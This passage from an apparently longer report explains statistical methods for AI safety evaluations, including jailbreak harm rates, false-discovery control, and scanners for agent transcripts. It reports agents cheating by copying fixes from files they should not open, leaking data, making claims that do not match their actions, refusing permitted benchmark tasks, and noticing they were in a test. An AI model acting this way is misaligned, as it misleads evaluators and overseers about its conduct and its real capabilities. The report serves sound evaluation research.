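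The team also published a subset of 41 requests that are easier to judge. On this subset, the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%, which is still poor. Choosing requests this way may also leave out subtle harms such as propaganda.

### Judged success and verified harm

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared success as scored by a judge with harm verified by a person. They made 225 attempts on each of two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, covering three harmful tasks. One researcher read every response the judge had scored as a success and counted it as harmful only if it gave concrete steps that somebody could carry out. The effective harm rate is the share of all attempts that passed this check.

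| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged successful | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Verified as harmful (effective harm rate) | 103 (45.8%) | 0 (0.0%) |

The judge's precision was 75% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. Claude's supposed failures were harmless reinterpretations of the request, educational answers with caveats, and refusals. Some of the refusals followed the requested format, and the judge often gave credit for this. A buyer who rejected every model with a judged success rate above 30% would have rejected both without seeing the difference between them.

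Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that their figures of 60.9% and 40.0% aren't comparable, because Claude judged GPT-4o's responses and GPT-4o judged Claude's. One person made each decision once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so agreement can't be measured. Nobody read the responses that the judge had scored as failures, so the effective harm rates may be too low. The attack procedure also adapted to each model over 15 rounds, so the attempts weren't independent and differed between models. Newer models have since replaced the two tested.

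The gap between the models is nevertheless convincing, because three automatic graders using the StrongREJECT rubric also found it. Two scored every response and rated 42.7% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's responses as harmful, compared with 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's. The third refused to score 51 responses, mostly GPT-4o's, and rated 13.6% of GPT-4o's remaining responses and 1.9% of Claude's as harmful. The figure of exactly zero for Claude is less certain, because it depends on the strict requirement for usable steps, whereas the rubric gives credit for partial compliance.

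### Combining categories of harm

Most sweeps cover several categories of harm, but readers want one number. Suppose two systems have the following rates. In the severity-weighted average, weapons have ten times the weight of each other category.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 4% |
| Harassment | 8% | 5% |
| Weapons | 1% | 6% |
| Plain average | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Severity-weighted average | 2.3% | 5.8% |
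| Worst category | 10% | 6% |

System B is safer by the plain average and by its worst category, but system A is safer by the severity-weighted average. Pooling all the requests implicitly weights each category by its size, so a category with 200 requests counts ten times as much as one with 20. Evaluators can instead weight categories by how often users make such requests, but this gives almost no weight to rare catastrophic harms. Riegler and colleagues cite a proposal to weight severity by how likely somebody is to carry out the threat, estimated from what doing so would cost.

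A worst-case summary reports the highest rate in any category. It stops a good result on fraud from hiding a bad one on weapons, but it ignores severity unless evaluators set a separate limit for each category. It is also biased upwards. If a system has a true rate of 5% in each of ten categories and evaluators test 50 requests per category, the highest observed rate will be about 10% on average. With 1,000 requests per category, it will be about 6%. A system tested on more categories, or with fewer requests in each, will therefore tend to look worse.

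If evaluators need a summary as well as the separate rates, they should choose the weights in advance and check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking.

### What a comparable rate must report

Many papers leave out information that readers need for a comparison. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omitted the calculation. At a minimum, evaluators should report:

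- **Requests:** where they came from, how many there were in each category, whether answering them would really break the stated rule, and whether anybody tuned the attack method on them.
- **System:** the exact version, the system prompt and the sampling settings, including temperature.
- **Attempts:** the maximum number per request, when the attempts stopped, the combining rule, and the rate for a single attempt.
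- **Judge:** the definition of success, the judge's version and full instructions, the material it saw, and the cutoff.
- **Judge errors:** sensitivity and specificity for each system and attack method, with the number of human labels behind them.
- **Results:** counts and confidence intervals for each category, both the raw and the corrected rates, and the weights used in any summary.

Evaluators should also save every response and verdict, and control access to the harmful responses. Other researchers can then apply a different judge or combining rule to the same outputs, which is usually impossible with only the published rate.

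## Telling surprising results from chance

Once every cell has a rate, the evaluators have to decide which cells need checking. A rate is surprising only if it differs from what they expected. For example, a 12% lying rate for model B in runs with the browser is alarming if its previous version lied in 3% of them, but unremarkable if it lied in 11%. Evaluators can get an expected rate from at least four sources.

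| Expectation | A cell stands out if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the model | Its rate has changed | A problem both versions have |
| Similar models | Its rate differs from theirs | A problem they all share |
| A forecast written in advance | Its rate is outside the forecast range | Anything nobody thought to forecast |
| An additive model of the table | Its rate differs from what its row and column predict | A problem that affects a whole row or column |

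A comparison with an earlier version is the easiest to explain, but the old rate also has sampling error. Suppose the rate of lying rose from 6% to 12%. With 100 runs on each version, the increase is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 runs on each, it is 4.7 standard errors. The evaluators should also rerun the old version with the current harness and judge, because either could have changed since the last sweep.

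When a model has no earlier version, evaluators can compare it with similar models. They need to choose the comparison group before they see the results, because almost any model looks odd next to some group of others.

Forecasts can reveal surprises that the other methods miss. If everybody expected new safety training to cut the rate of lying from 6% to 1%, a rate of 6% is a surprise, even though it matches the earlier version, similar models and the rest of the table. Writing the forecast down first also stops people from believing afterwards that they had expected the result. But forecasters are often overconfident. If somebody gives 80% ranges for 50 cells, about ten results should fall outside them even if the forecaster is well calibrated. If 25 fall outside, the cause is probably the forecaster's overconfidence rather than anomalies in the cells.

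### An additive model of the table

Writing 480 separate forecasts is impractical, but an additive model fitted to the table gives an expected rate for each cell. It assumes that each AI model and each scaffold shifts the rate by a fixed amount. The residual is the difference between the observed rate and the expected rate. A large residual suggests an interaction between the AI model and the scaffold.

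Suppose three models with three scaffolds delete files without permission at these rates, in percent:

| | Chat | Browser | Notes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Model C | 3 | 5 | 19 | 9 |
| Mean | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5.7 |

The usual prediction for a cell is its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. For model C with notes, this is 9 + 9 − 5.7 = 12.3, so the residual is 19 − 12.3 = 6.7 points.

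That is far too small. In the rest of the table, the browser adds two points to a model's chat rate and notes add one, so model C with notes should be at about 4%. The outlier raised its row and column means, and therefore its own expected value. It also distorts the other cells. Model A with notes gets a residual of −3.3, so it looks unusually safe although its rate is ordinary.

Median polish avoids this by using medians, which one extreme value barely affects. It subtracts the median of each row from that row, then the median of each column from that column, and repeats until nothing changes:

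1. The row medians are 3, 5 and 5. Subtracting them leaves (−1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 14).
2. The column medians are now −1, 1 and 0. Subtracting them leaves zeros in the first two rows and (−1, −1, 14) in the last.
3. The median of the last row is −1. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 15).

The residual for model C with notes is now 15 points, and every other residual is zero. The difference between the two methods is largest in small tables. With means, an outlier keeps only about 44% of its true size in a table of three rows and three columns, but 70% in a table of eight rows and five columns.

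The residuals from median polish can miss an anomaly that affects a whole row or column. If model C deleted files in 19% of runs with all three scaffolds, the method would treat this as a property of the model, and model C's residuals would all be small. Evaluators should therefore look at the row and column effects as well as the residuals.

Whether a result looks surprising also depends on the scale used. Suppose a scaffold doubles every model's rate, from 2% to 4% for one model and from 8% to 16% for another. An additive fit predicts 10% for the second model, which leaves a residual of six points even though the doubling was uniform. Effects on rates near zero are often proportional like this, and fitting the log odds usually works better for them.

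A residual also has to be larger than chance would explain. If the true deletion rate is 4%, a cell with 100 runs will almost never show 19%, but a cell with ten runs has about a 6% chance of showing at least two deletions, a rate of 20% or more. In a large table with ten runs per cell, many cells will therefore have a residual of about 15 points by chance.

### Thousands of comparisons

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Testing at the 5% level means flagging every result with a p-value of 0.05 or less. This is reasonable for one test, but a sweep that scores 480 configurations for ten behaviours runs 4,800 tests. If none of the effects are real, about 240 results will be flagged by chance.

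Most flags can still be false when some of the effects are real. Suppose 48 of the 4,800 effects are real and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The evaluators will get about 38 correct flags and 238 false ones, so 86% of the flags will be false. The same problem arises when a judge screens for a rare behaviour.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 4,800 tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.00001 to be flagged, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. A cell with 1,000 runs and an expected rate of 6% then needs an observed rate of roughly 9% to be flagged, compared with roughly 7% without the correction. That is a large loss of sensitivity if people are going to check the flags anyway.

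The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a threshold of (rank ÷ number of tests) × the chosen level. It then flags the last result whose p-value is at or below its threshold, along with every result before it in the order.

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.06, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At the 5% level, the first five compare as follows:

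| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.025 | No |

The other five are also above their thresholds, so the procedure keeps three results. The evaluators would keep four without a correction and one with the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.005 for every test.

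The procedure can keep a result that misses its own threshold. If the second p-value were 0.011 instead of 0.008, the procedure would still keep it because the third one passes. The thresholds get looser as more results pass, since one false flag matters less among 20 than among two.

The right level depends on how the flagged results will be used. At 20%, the procedure would keep five of the ten results, and up to a fifth of such flags would be false on average. That rate may be fine for a list of transcripts to read but much too high for a table in a published report.

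The guarantee depends on the p-values being valid and every test being counted. Evaluators who slice the data 20 ways and report one have run 20 tests. The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. A stricter version works under any dependence. With ten tests, it divides every threshold by about 2.9 and would keep only the first result here. No version corrects for a judge that makes more mistakes in one cell than in another.

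### Why extreme results shrink

A cell that stands out in a sweep will usually look less extreme on a retest. Suppose all 480 cells have a true rate of 6%, with 100 runs in each. By chance alone, the highest observed rate will average about 14%. New runs in that cell will give about 6%, and a careless evaluator might conclude that the model has been fixed.

The same thing happens when some of the differences are real. A cell reaches the top of the table partly because its true rate is high and partly because its error went upwards, and only the true rate carries over to the next test. If both the true rates and the errors follow bell curves,

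best estimate = average rate + [true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)] × (observed rate − average rate).

Suppose the true rates have an average of 6% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard deviation of the error is about 2.4 points, so the fraction in brackets is about 0.41. An observed rate of 14% then gives a best estimate of 9.3% for the true rate. With 1,000 runs, the estimate would be about 13%.

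This formula is a poor guide to the cells that matter most in a safety sweep, because it assumes that very high true rates are as rare as a bell curve predicts. If one configuration is badly broken in a way the others are not, the formula will pull its rate too far towards the average. Running the flagged cell again and reporting the new rate on its own is better. Pooling the new runs with the old ones would keep some of the luck that got the cell flagged.

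### Differences that nobody named in advance

So far, the evaluators have known which behaviour they were counting. But a new version of a model might change in ways that no rubric covers. A person or model then has to read the outputs and suggest what has changed, and the suggestion's fit to those same outputs is only weak evidence that it is right.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, deal with this by proposing differences on one set of prompts and testing them on another. Their pipeline compares a model with a modified version of itself:

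1. It sorts a large set of prompts into groups on related topics, and both models answer the same prompts.
2. Within each group, it sets some of the prompts aside. GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model to the remaining prompts and writes a short statement of how the models differ.
3. A cheaper model, the discriminator, reads the statement along with one prompt that was set aside and one model's answer to it. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
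4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models better than chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, at 5%, decides which statements to keep.
5. GPT-5 summarises the themes that recur in the surviving statements.

All answers to one prompt stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the discriminator could be tested on an answer almost identical to one GPT-5 had read when it wrote the statement. The strength of each difference is the AUROC of the discriminator's scores, where 0.5 again means guessing.

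To check the pipeline, the researchers planted known differences between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They instructed one copy to adopt one of 36 personas and left the other alone. They ran the comparison four times for each persona, using 35 groups of prompts written for the other personas. In every run, at least one surviving statement described the planted persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced one.

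This shows that the pipeline can find a strong difference even with prompts on other subjects. The result is less informative about subtle differences, because the researchers chose personas that show up clearly in free text and counted a single match out of 35 as success. Nearly all of the statements passed the statistical test, including the third or so that didn't describe the persona. According to Pope and colleagues, these usually captured related but vaguer traits. They also separated the models somewhat less well, with a mean AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.96 for the statements that named the persona. A statement can therefore distinguish two models without identifying what changed.

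### Three modified models

The researchers then applied the pipeline to three modified models whose side effects they didn't know. They used three sets of prompts: Persona (statements about values and personality), BOLD (openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the average number of surviving statements over three runs.

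| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

In the first modification, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the new model worked through prompts step by step and stayed on topic. Less predictably, it also identified itself as an AI without personal goals and rejected harmful statements more consistently, while the original sometimes took on characters who wanted autonomy or power. The researchers suggest that the new model picked up these habits from the reasoning, because DeepSeek's developers had trained their model heavily on human feedback.

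The second used a method called ROME to change ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. A conventional test, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, showed almost no change on the Persona statements. The pipeline found that the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and sometimes described entertainers as political figures from those places. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so that edit had probably affected unrelated answers. The edited model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires and, according to the summary, was more willing to justify harm.

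The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It showed no differences on the Persona prompts, but on BOLD it left more sentences incomplete and got more facts wrong. The effect was mild, with no AUROC above 0.644. An evaluator who had used only the Persona prompts would have missed these side effects.

A statement that passes the test has helped the discriminator guess which model wrote an answer, so it is connected in some way to a real difference between the models. But the statements often bundle several claims, and one accurate claim can be enough for the whole statement to pass. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries of themes were not themselves tested. So far, then, the claim that editing ten facts made a model more willing to justify harm is only a good reason to run a targeted experiment.

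The Benjamini–Hochberg p-value threshold loosens as more statements pass. When 108 of 135 statements passed, the threshold for the weakest of them was 0.04, compared with 0.0004 for a statement passing alone. With 120 judgements per statement, this lowered the required AUROC from about 0.68 to about 0.59.

The pipeline costs only about $0.09 per statement, but it is unsuitable for detecting rare behaviour. If the modified model does something distinctive in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the original, the best possible AUROC is about 0.505. By the paper's planning formula, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would take more than 80,000 judgements, even for a single uncorrected test. The experiments used between 80 and 400 per statement. Each answer was a single reply of at most 112 tokens, so the pipeline could not find differences that appear only in longer conversations.

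*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models by the probability each gives to every word in about 80 million words of existing text. A small neural network then groups words that appear in similar contexts and that one model predicts better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size were almost equally good at predicting the text overall, yet the method found more differences between them than in any other comparison. For example, OLMo was better at predicting certain separators, while Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and sequences of tabs.

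A model may not write more of the words it predicts well, so the researchers tested eight such differences by counting the relevant strings in 500 freely written texts from each model. Six of the eight predictions were statistically significant at the 5% level. All six would remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and three would under the Bonferroni correction. The method generates hypotheses for other tests. It needs access to word probabilities, which many developers of closed models don't provide, and most of what it finds is about formatting and style.

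### Testing patterns during the search

Pope and colleagues fix the number of statements before they test any. A more flexible search would drop ideas whose first results are weak and run more tests on the promising ones. Investigator agents such as Petri work roughly like this, but ordinary p-values don't account for choosing tests based on earlier results.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCO, a method from Google DeepMind that looks for patterns instead of individual examples, such as one long summary of a novel. A pattern is a claim such as "the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words more than 20% of the time". The null hypothesis is that the true share of summaries over 100 words is 20% or less, and rejecting it counts as a discovery.

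The researchers first measured how reliable model-driven searches are without a statistical test. They tried five methods, ranging from asking the target model to describe its own behaviour to using an investigator agent that keeps a log and adapts its questions. Each method had to find patterns in five tasks, such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English, or an image generator drawing mostly right-handed people.

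No list of true patterns exists, so they retested every claimed discovery with 100 new queries. If a claim is false, its new p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of all false claims should have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share of false claims. If two of ten claims have p-values above 0.5, about four are probably false.

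Every method's false discovery rate, averaged over all the tasks, was about 0.4 or higher. The investigator agent's rate was 0.27 on the text tasks and 0.53 on the image tasks. Asking a model about its own behaviour was the worst method for text, with a rate of 0.93. These were not safety tasks, but the agents used their own judgment to decide what counted as a discovery, as they do in many audits. The patterns such an agent reports are at best hypotheses to test.

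### How DISCO accumulates evidence

DISCO measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it. The chance that an e-value reaches 20 when the null hypothesis is true is at most 5%.

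A p-value can be converted into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluators choose in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.25 becomes an e-value of 1, and a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5.

The advantage of e-values is that evaluators can multiply those from successive rounds of new queries. Suppose the hypothesis is that the assistant claims a failed backup succeeded in more than 5% of runs in which the user mentions a deadline. If three rounds each give a p-value of 0.01, the running product goes from 5 to 25 to 125. The product is a valid e-value whether the evaluators stop after one round or continue because the first looked promising. The disadvantage is that a single e-value is weaker evidence than it might appear. With κ = 0.5, an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

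A DISCO search repeats the following steps until it has used up its budget of queries:

1. A model chooses a hypothesis to test, either a new one or one it has already tested.
2. A separate model writes a batch of new queries, between 20 and 50 in the experiments, and the target model answers them.
3. A statistical test, fixed before the first query for that hypothesis, gives a p-value. DISCO converts it and multiplies it into the running product.
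4. DISCO places the product in a bin. The main version had three bins: below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or above.
5. It freezes the hypothesis, which means no further testing, if the product reaches 50 or after three rounds. It also abandons any hypothesis in the lowest bin.

The model that chooses the next hypothesis receives only the texts of earlier hypotheses, the number of times each was tested, and the bins. It does not receive the exact products or the target's answers. The final selection depends on this restriction, though it seems wasteful.

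### The final selection

At the end, DISCO sorts the running products from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (the k-th largest e-value) ÷ (number of hypotheses) ≥ 1 ÷ (chosen level).

The eBH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, reports the top k hypotheses as discoveries. Unlike the original, it works no matter how the hypotheses are related, which is useful when a model proposes many overlapping ones.

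Suppose the budget covers 60 rounds, and the search tests 20 hypotheses three times each. The three largest e-values are 125, 90 and 70, and the rest are near 1. At a level of 10%, the thresholds are:

| k | e-value | Threshold with 20 hypotheses | Threshold with 60 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 200 | 600 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 70 | 67 | 200 |

With 20 hypotheses, the third e-value is above its threshold, so all three count as discoveries, even though the first two are below theirs. With 60 hypotheses, none of the three is above its threshold.

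Standard eBH would have to use the stricter thresholds, because the search could have tested 60 hypotheses once each and the evaluators have to fix the number of hypotheses before they start. They can't count the hypotheses afterwards, because the count may depend on luck. For example, a search might stop proposing new hypotheses whenever an old one gets a high score. It would then end up with few hypotheses, and therefore lenient thresholds, when a false hypothesis had scored high by chance.

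The bins break this link because two false hypotheses with products of 2 and 40 look the same to the model that runs the search, so the difference can't affect how many hypotheses it tries. DISCO can therefore use the actual count of 20. The protection fails only if a false hypothesis reaches the top bin, and freezing limits how many chances there are for that to happen. DISCO also adjusts the level used in the final selection to allow for what the bins reveal, an adjustment the example above leaves out.

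In the experiments, a false hypothesis reached the top bin with an average probability of at most about 3%, so the promised limit of 10% held with about 97% probability. Including the remaining cases raises the overall limit to roughly 13%. Other settings can be worse. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 5% but the guaranteed limit is 12%, mainly because κ is low and false hypotheses reach the top bin too often.

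### What DISCO gains

The researchers first added eBH to the five earlier methods. Each method used half its budget to find patterns and the other half to test them. False discovery rates dropped to around the 10% target, although a few combinations on the image tasks stayed above it. But the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries, probably in part because the budget was split.

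BUW-EBH, DISCO's closest competitor in the table below, also tests hypotheses during the search but requires their number to be set in advance. A discovery counted as true if it passed a new test at the 5% level.

| Method | True discoveries, text tasks | True discoveries, image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| BUW-EBH | 4.4 | 4.1 |
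| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than BUW-EBH, with an estimated false discovery rate of about 1% or less. The gain varied between tasks. DISCO averaged 11.7 true discoveries about when GPT-4o mini avoids hedging, compared with 6.5 for BUW-EBH. Both methods found only about one pattern in when an image generator draws accurate reflections.

Hiding the answers from the search didn't seem to reduce the number of true discoveries. The researchers also ran a version in which the search could read the answers and see the exact products, but which had a weaker guarantee. On the text tasks, that version made 5.3 true discoveries, compared with 8.9 for the version with three bins. The two were nearly equal on the image tasks.

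A much simpler rule did about as well in these experiments. It counts a discovery as soon as a running product reaches 10, with no correction for the number of hypotheses. On the text tasks, it made 7.9 true discoveries with a false discovery rate of about 1%. But in a simulation where real patterns were sparse, it exceeded its target false discovery rate, while DISCO stayed within it. Most searches for dangerous behaviour are probably closer to the simulation, because most of their hypotheses will be false.

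### What the guarantees leave out

Limiting false discoveries doesn't ensure that the true ones matter. A model may really write longer recipes in French, but few people need to know that. With enough runs, nearly every difference becomes statistically significant. If two models delete files in 2.0% and 2.6% of 10,000 runs each, the gap is almost three standard errors, but a user would never notice it. Evaluators should decide in advance how large a difference must be to be worth reporting, then test whether the difference exceeds that threshold rather than whether it differs from zero.

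The false discovery rate also counts all discoveries equally. If a search reports 19 true patterns about formatting and one false claim that the model sabotages code, only 5% of its discoveries are false, but readers are most likely to remember the false one. The formatting patterns may have helped the false claim pass, because each result that passes loosens the thresholds for the others. Serious behaviours should therefore go on a separate list with its own correction.

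The guarantees also don't extend to other prompts. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may hold only for queries written in a particular way, and leave this question to later work. New queries generated by the same model would be written in similar ways, so they could reproduce such a pattern every time. Pope and colleagues checked part of this by testing each statement on other groups of prompts. For the model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the average AUROC on the Persona prompts fell from 0.74 to 0.69. The drop was small, but those prompts came from the same collection and had the same format. A stronger test would use prompts from another source, ideally written by people who haven't seen the claimed pattern.

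## Searching transcripts by machine

The methods described so far work on scores or short replies. An agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens, and two runs with the same score may have little in common. For example, if one agent fixes a program and another copies the fix from a file it should not have opened, both get a passing score.

Singapore's and South Korea's AI safety institutes tested whether three agents leaked data while doing their tasks. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that agents that completed a task had often looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. The transcripts also showed agents whose claims didn't match their actions, and simulated users that swapped roles with the agent.

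The UK AI Security Institute warns that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reviews 6,390 transcripts from the institute's automated safety tests. In roughly 30% of its tasks, one model used the answer-submission tool to refuse. A scorer that checks only the answer would count each of these refusals as a failed attempt.

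If that model passed 42% of all its tasks, it passed 60% of the ones it attempted. Neither figure shows how it would do on the tasks it refused. This matters a lot in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a reader could take the low score to mean that the model can't do the tasks, when it might be able to do them if somebody got around the refusals.

### Four ways to search

The simplest search looks for a fixed pattern, such as the error message "command not found", a run that hit its token limit, or a success in suspiciously few steps. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses anything phrased differently.

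A prompted scanner is a language model given a description of what to look for. It can recognise a refusal in almost any wording, but it makes mistakes and finds only what somebody thought to describe.

Evaluators can use clustering without first describing the behaviour they are looking for. Software turns each transcript, or a short summary of it, into a list of numbers and groups the transcripts whose numbers are similar. Evaluators then read a few from each group. A group of thirty runs that end with the agent giving up after the same error could expose a fault nobody suspected. But the groups may reflect the subject of the task more than the agent's conduct, and a behaviour that appears in only one run won't form a group.

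Evaluators can also ask a model an open-ended question, such as where a failed run departed from the known solution. This is a good way to generate hypotheses, which a scanner with a fixed description then has to test on the rest of the transcripts.

Researchers do much of this searching with two tools, Docent and Inspect Scout. Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, lets people explore a collection of transcripts interactively with a model's help. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team used it to find leaked test items. Docent's developers also reported that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, contained a file path that included the word "benchmark", which revealed to the agent that it was in a test. Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs developed with UK AISI, is a library for writing scanners and running them over many transcripts. It can make a scanner cite the messages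 behind each verdict, and it compares verdicts with human labels.

Government evaluators use such tools on their own tests. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using them to find and fix cases of cheating.

### A refusal scanner in seven steps

Dubois and colleagues set out a procedure for transcript analysis and illustrate it with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges:

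1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether anything had made the results invalid.
2. Prepare the database. They removed empty and incomplete runs and put the rest in a standard format, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Explore. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the low-scoring runs. Some agents had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.
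4. Refine the question. "Can we trust the results?" became "Are refusals causing failures?", with a list of direct and indirect signs of refusal.
5. Develop the scanner. It sorts runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent refuses at some point but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task).
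6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance by rerunning the refused tasks or testing whether refusals predict failure.

In the fifth step, the scanner reads the whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. On the first small batches, the scanner model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so the team rewrote the prompt to make its task clear. Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking the scanner to explain its reasoning before it gives a grade and to cite the supporting passage, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

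The refusal scanner did extremely well in validation. On 400 transcripts, its F1 score for refusal or no refusal was 0.998, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

The score is close to 1 only if both are high. The 0.998 may not hold elsewhere, because refusals are usually explicit and one researcher supplied the labels. The validation results also led the team to redefine indirect refusals to include cases where an agent gives up and declares the task unsolvable. The team then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set, so any improvement on that set is hard to interpret. The paper is also unclear about whether the score belongs to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, which matters because the paper recommends validating again whenever the scanner model changes.

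Dubois and colleagues list basic questions that nobody has answered properly, including how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer and whether scanners do worse when they look for several behaviours at once rather than one.

### Scanners that look for flaws in benchmarks

The best public test of harder scanners is *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026). Its researchers broadly followed the seven steps to build scanners for four kinds of flaw:

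- Ground truth access: the agent can get the answer without doing the task.
- Tool failure: a broken tool or missing package stops the agent.
- Answer format ambiguity: the instructions leave out a requirement, so the scorer may reject a correct answer.
- Guessing vulnerability: the agent can pass by guessing.

Five people graded transcripts from 0 to 3 for each flaw. A 0 meant no evidence, a 1 meant inconclusive evidence, a 2 meant a clear flaw that didn't seem to affect the evaluation's validity, and a 3 meant a flaw that changed which runs passed. The scanners used the same scale, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

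The researchers wrote the scanner prompts using a development set with 770 human-graded transcripts. Real flaws were scarce, so they added artificial ones by altering tasks and prompts. They then froze the scanners and tested them on a held-out set, in which people graded 742 transcripts. Two benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, appeared in both sets, with different tasks in each, so the test was only partly on unfamiliar benchmarks. The graders could see the scanners' verdicts on the held-out set, which probably helped them notice flaws but may also have biased their grades towards those verdicts.

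GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners with identical prompts. These are the held-out results, weighted to allow for the oversampling of flagged transcripts:

| Flaw | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 62% | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 69% | 0.54 |
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% | 0.50 |
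| Ground truth access | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% | 0.50 |
| Answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 37% | 0.30 |
| Answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 31% | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 16% | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 12% | 0.14 |

F1 ranged from 0.14 to 0.74, but much of that variation reflects how common each flaw was. Judging from the published figures, roughly a fifth of the transcripts had a guessing flaw and only about 3% to 6% had a tool failure. If guessing flaws had been present in 4% of transcripts, the same GPT-5.4 scanner would have had an F1 of about 0.35 for guessing instead of 0.74. GPT-5.4's tool failure scanner is therefore better than its F1 suggests. Sonnet's is poor, since it flagged 17% of the transcripts with a tool failure and 8% of those without one.

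The two models often disagreed, most of all about tool failures. GPT-5.4 frequently flagged agents that had trouble installing software in CORE-Bench, while Sonnet correctly treated installation as part of the task. Neither scanner had much information about what each benchmark's designers intended, and human graders often needed this information to decide.

Evaluators can make use of disagreement between models by flagging a transcript if either model flags it. For answer format flaws, this raised sensitivity to 61% and F1 to 0.40, better than either model alone. For the other three flaws, the combined F1 was slightly below that of the better single model. The researchers say that combining scanners often helped, which is true of sensitivity, but the extra false alarms offset most of the gain.

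### What the scanners found

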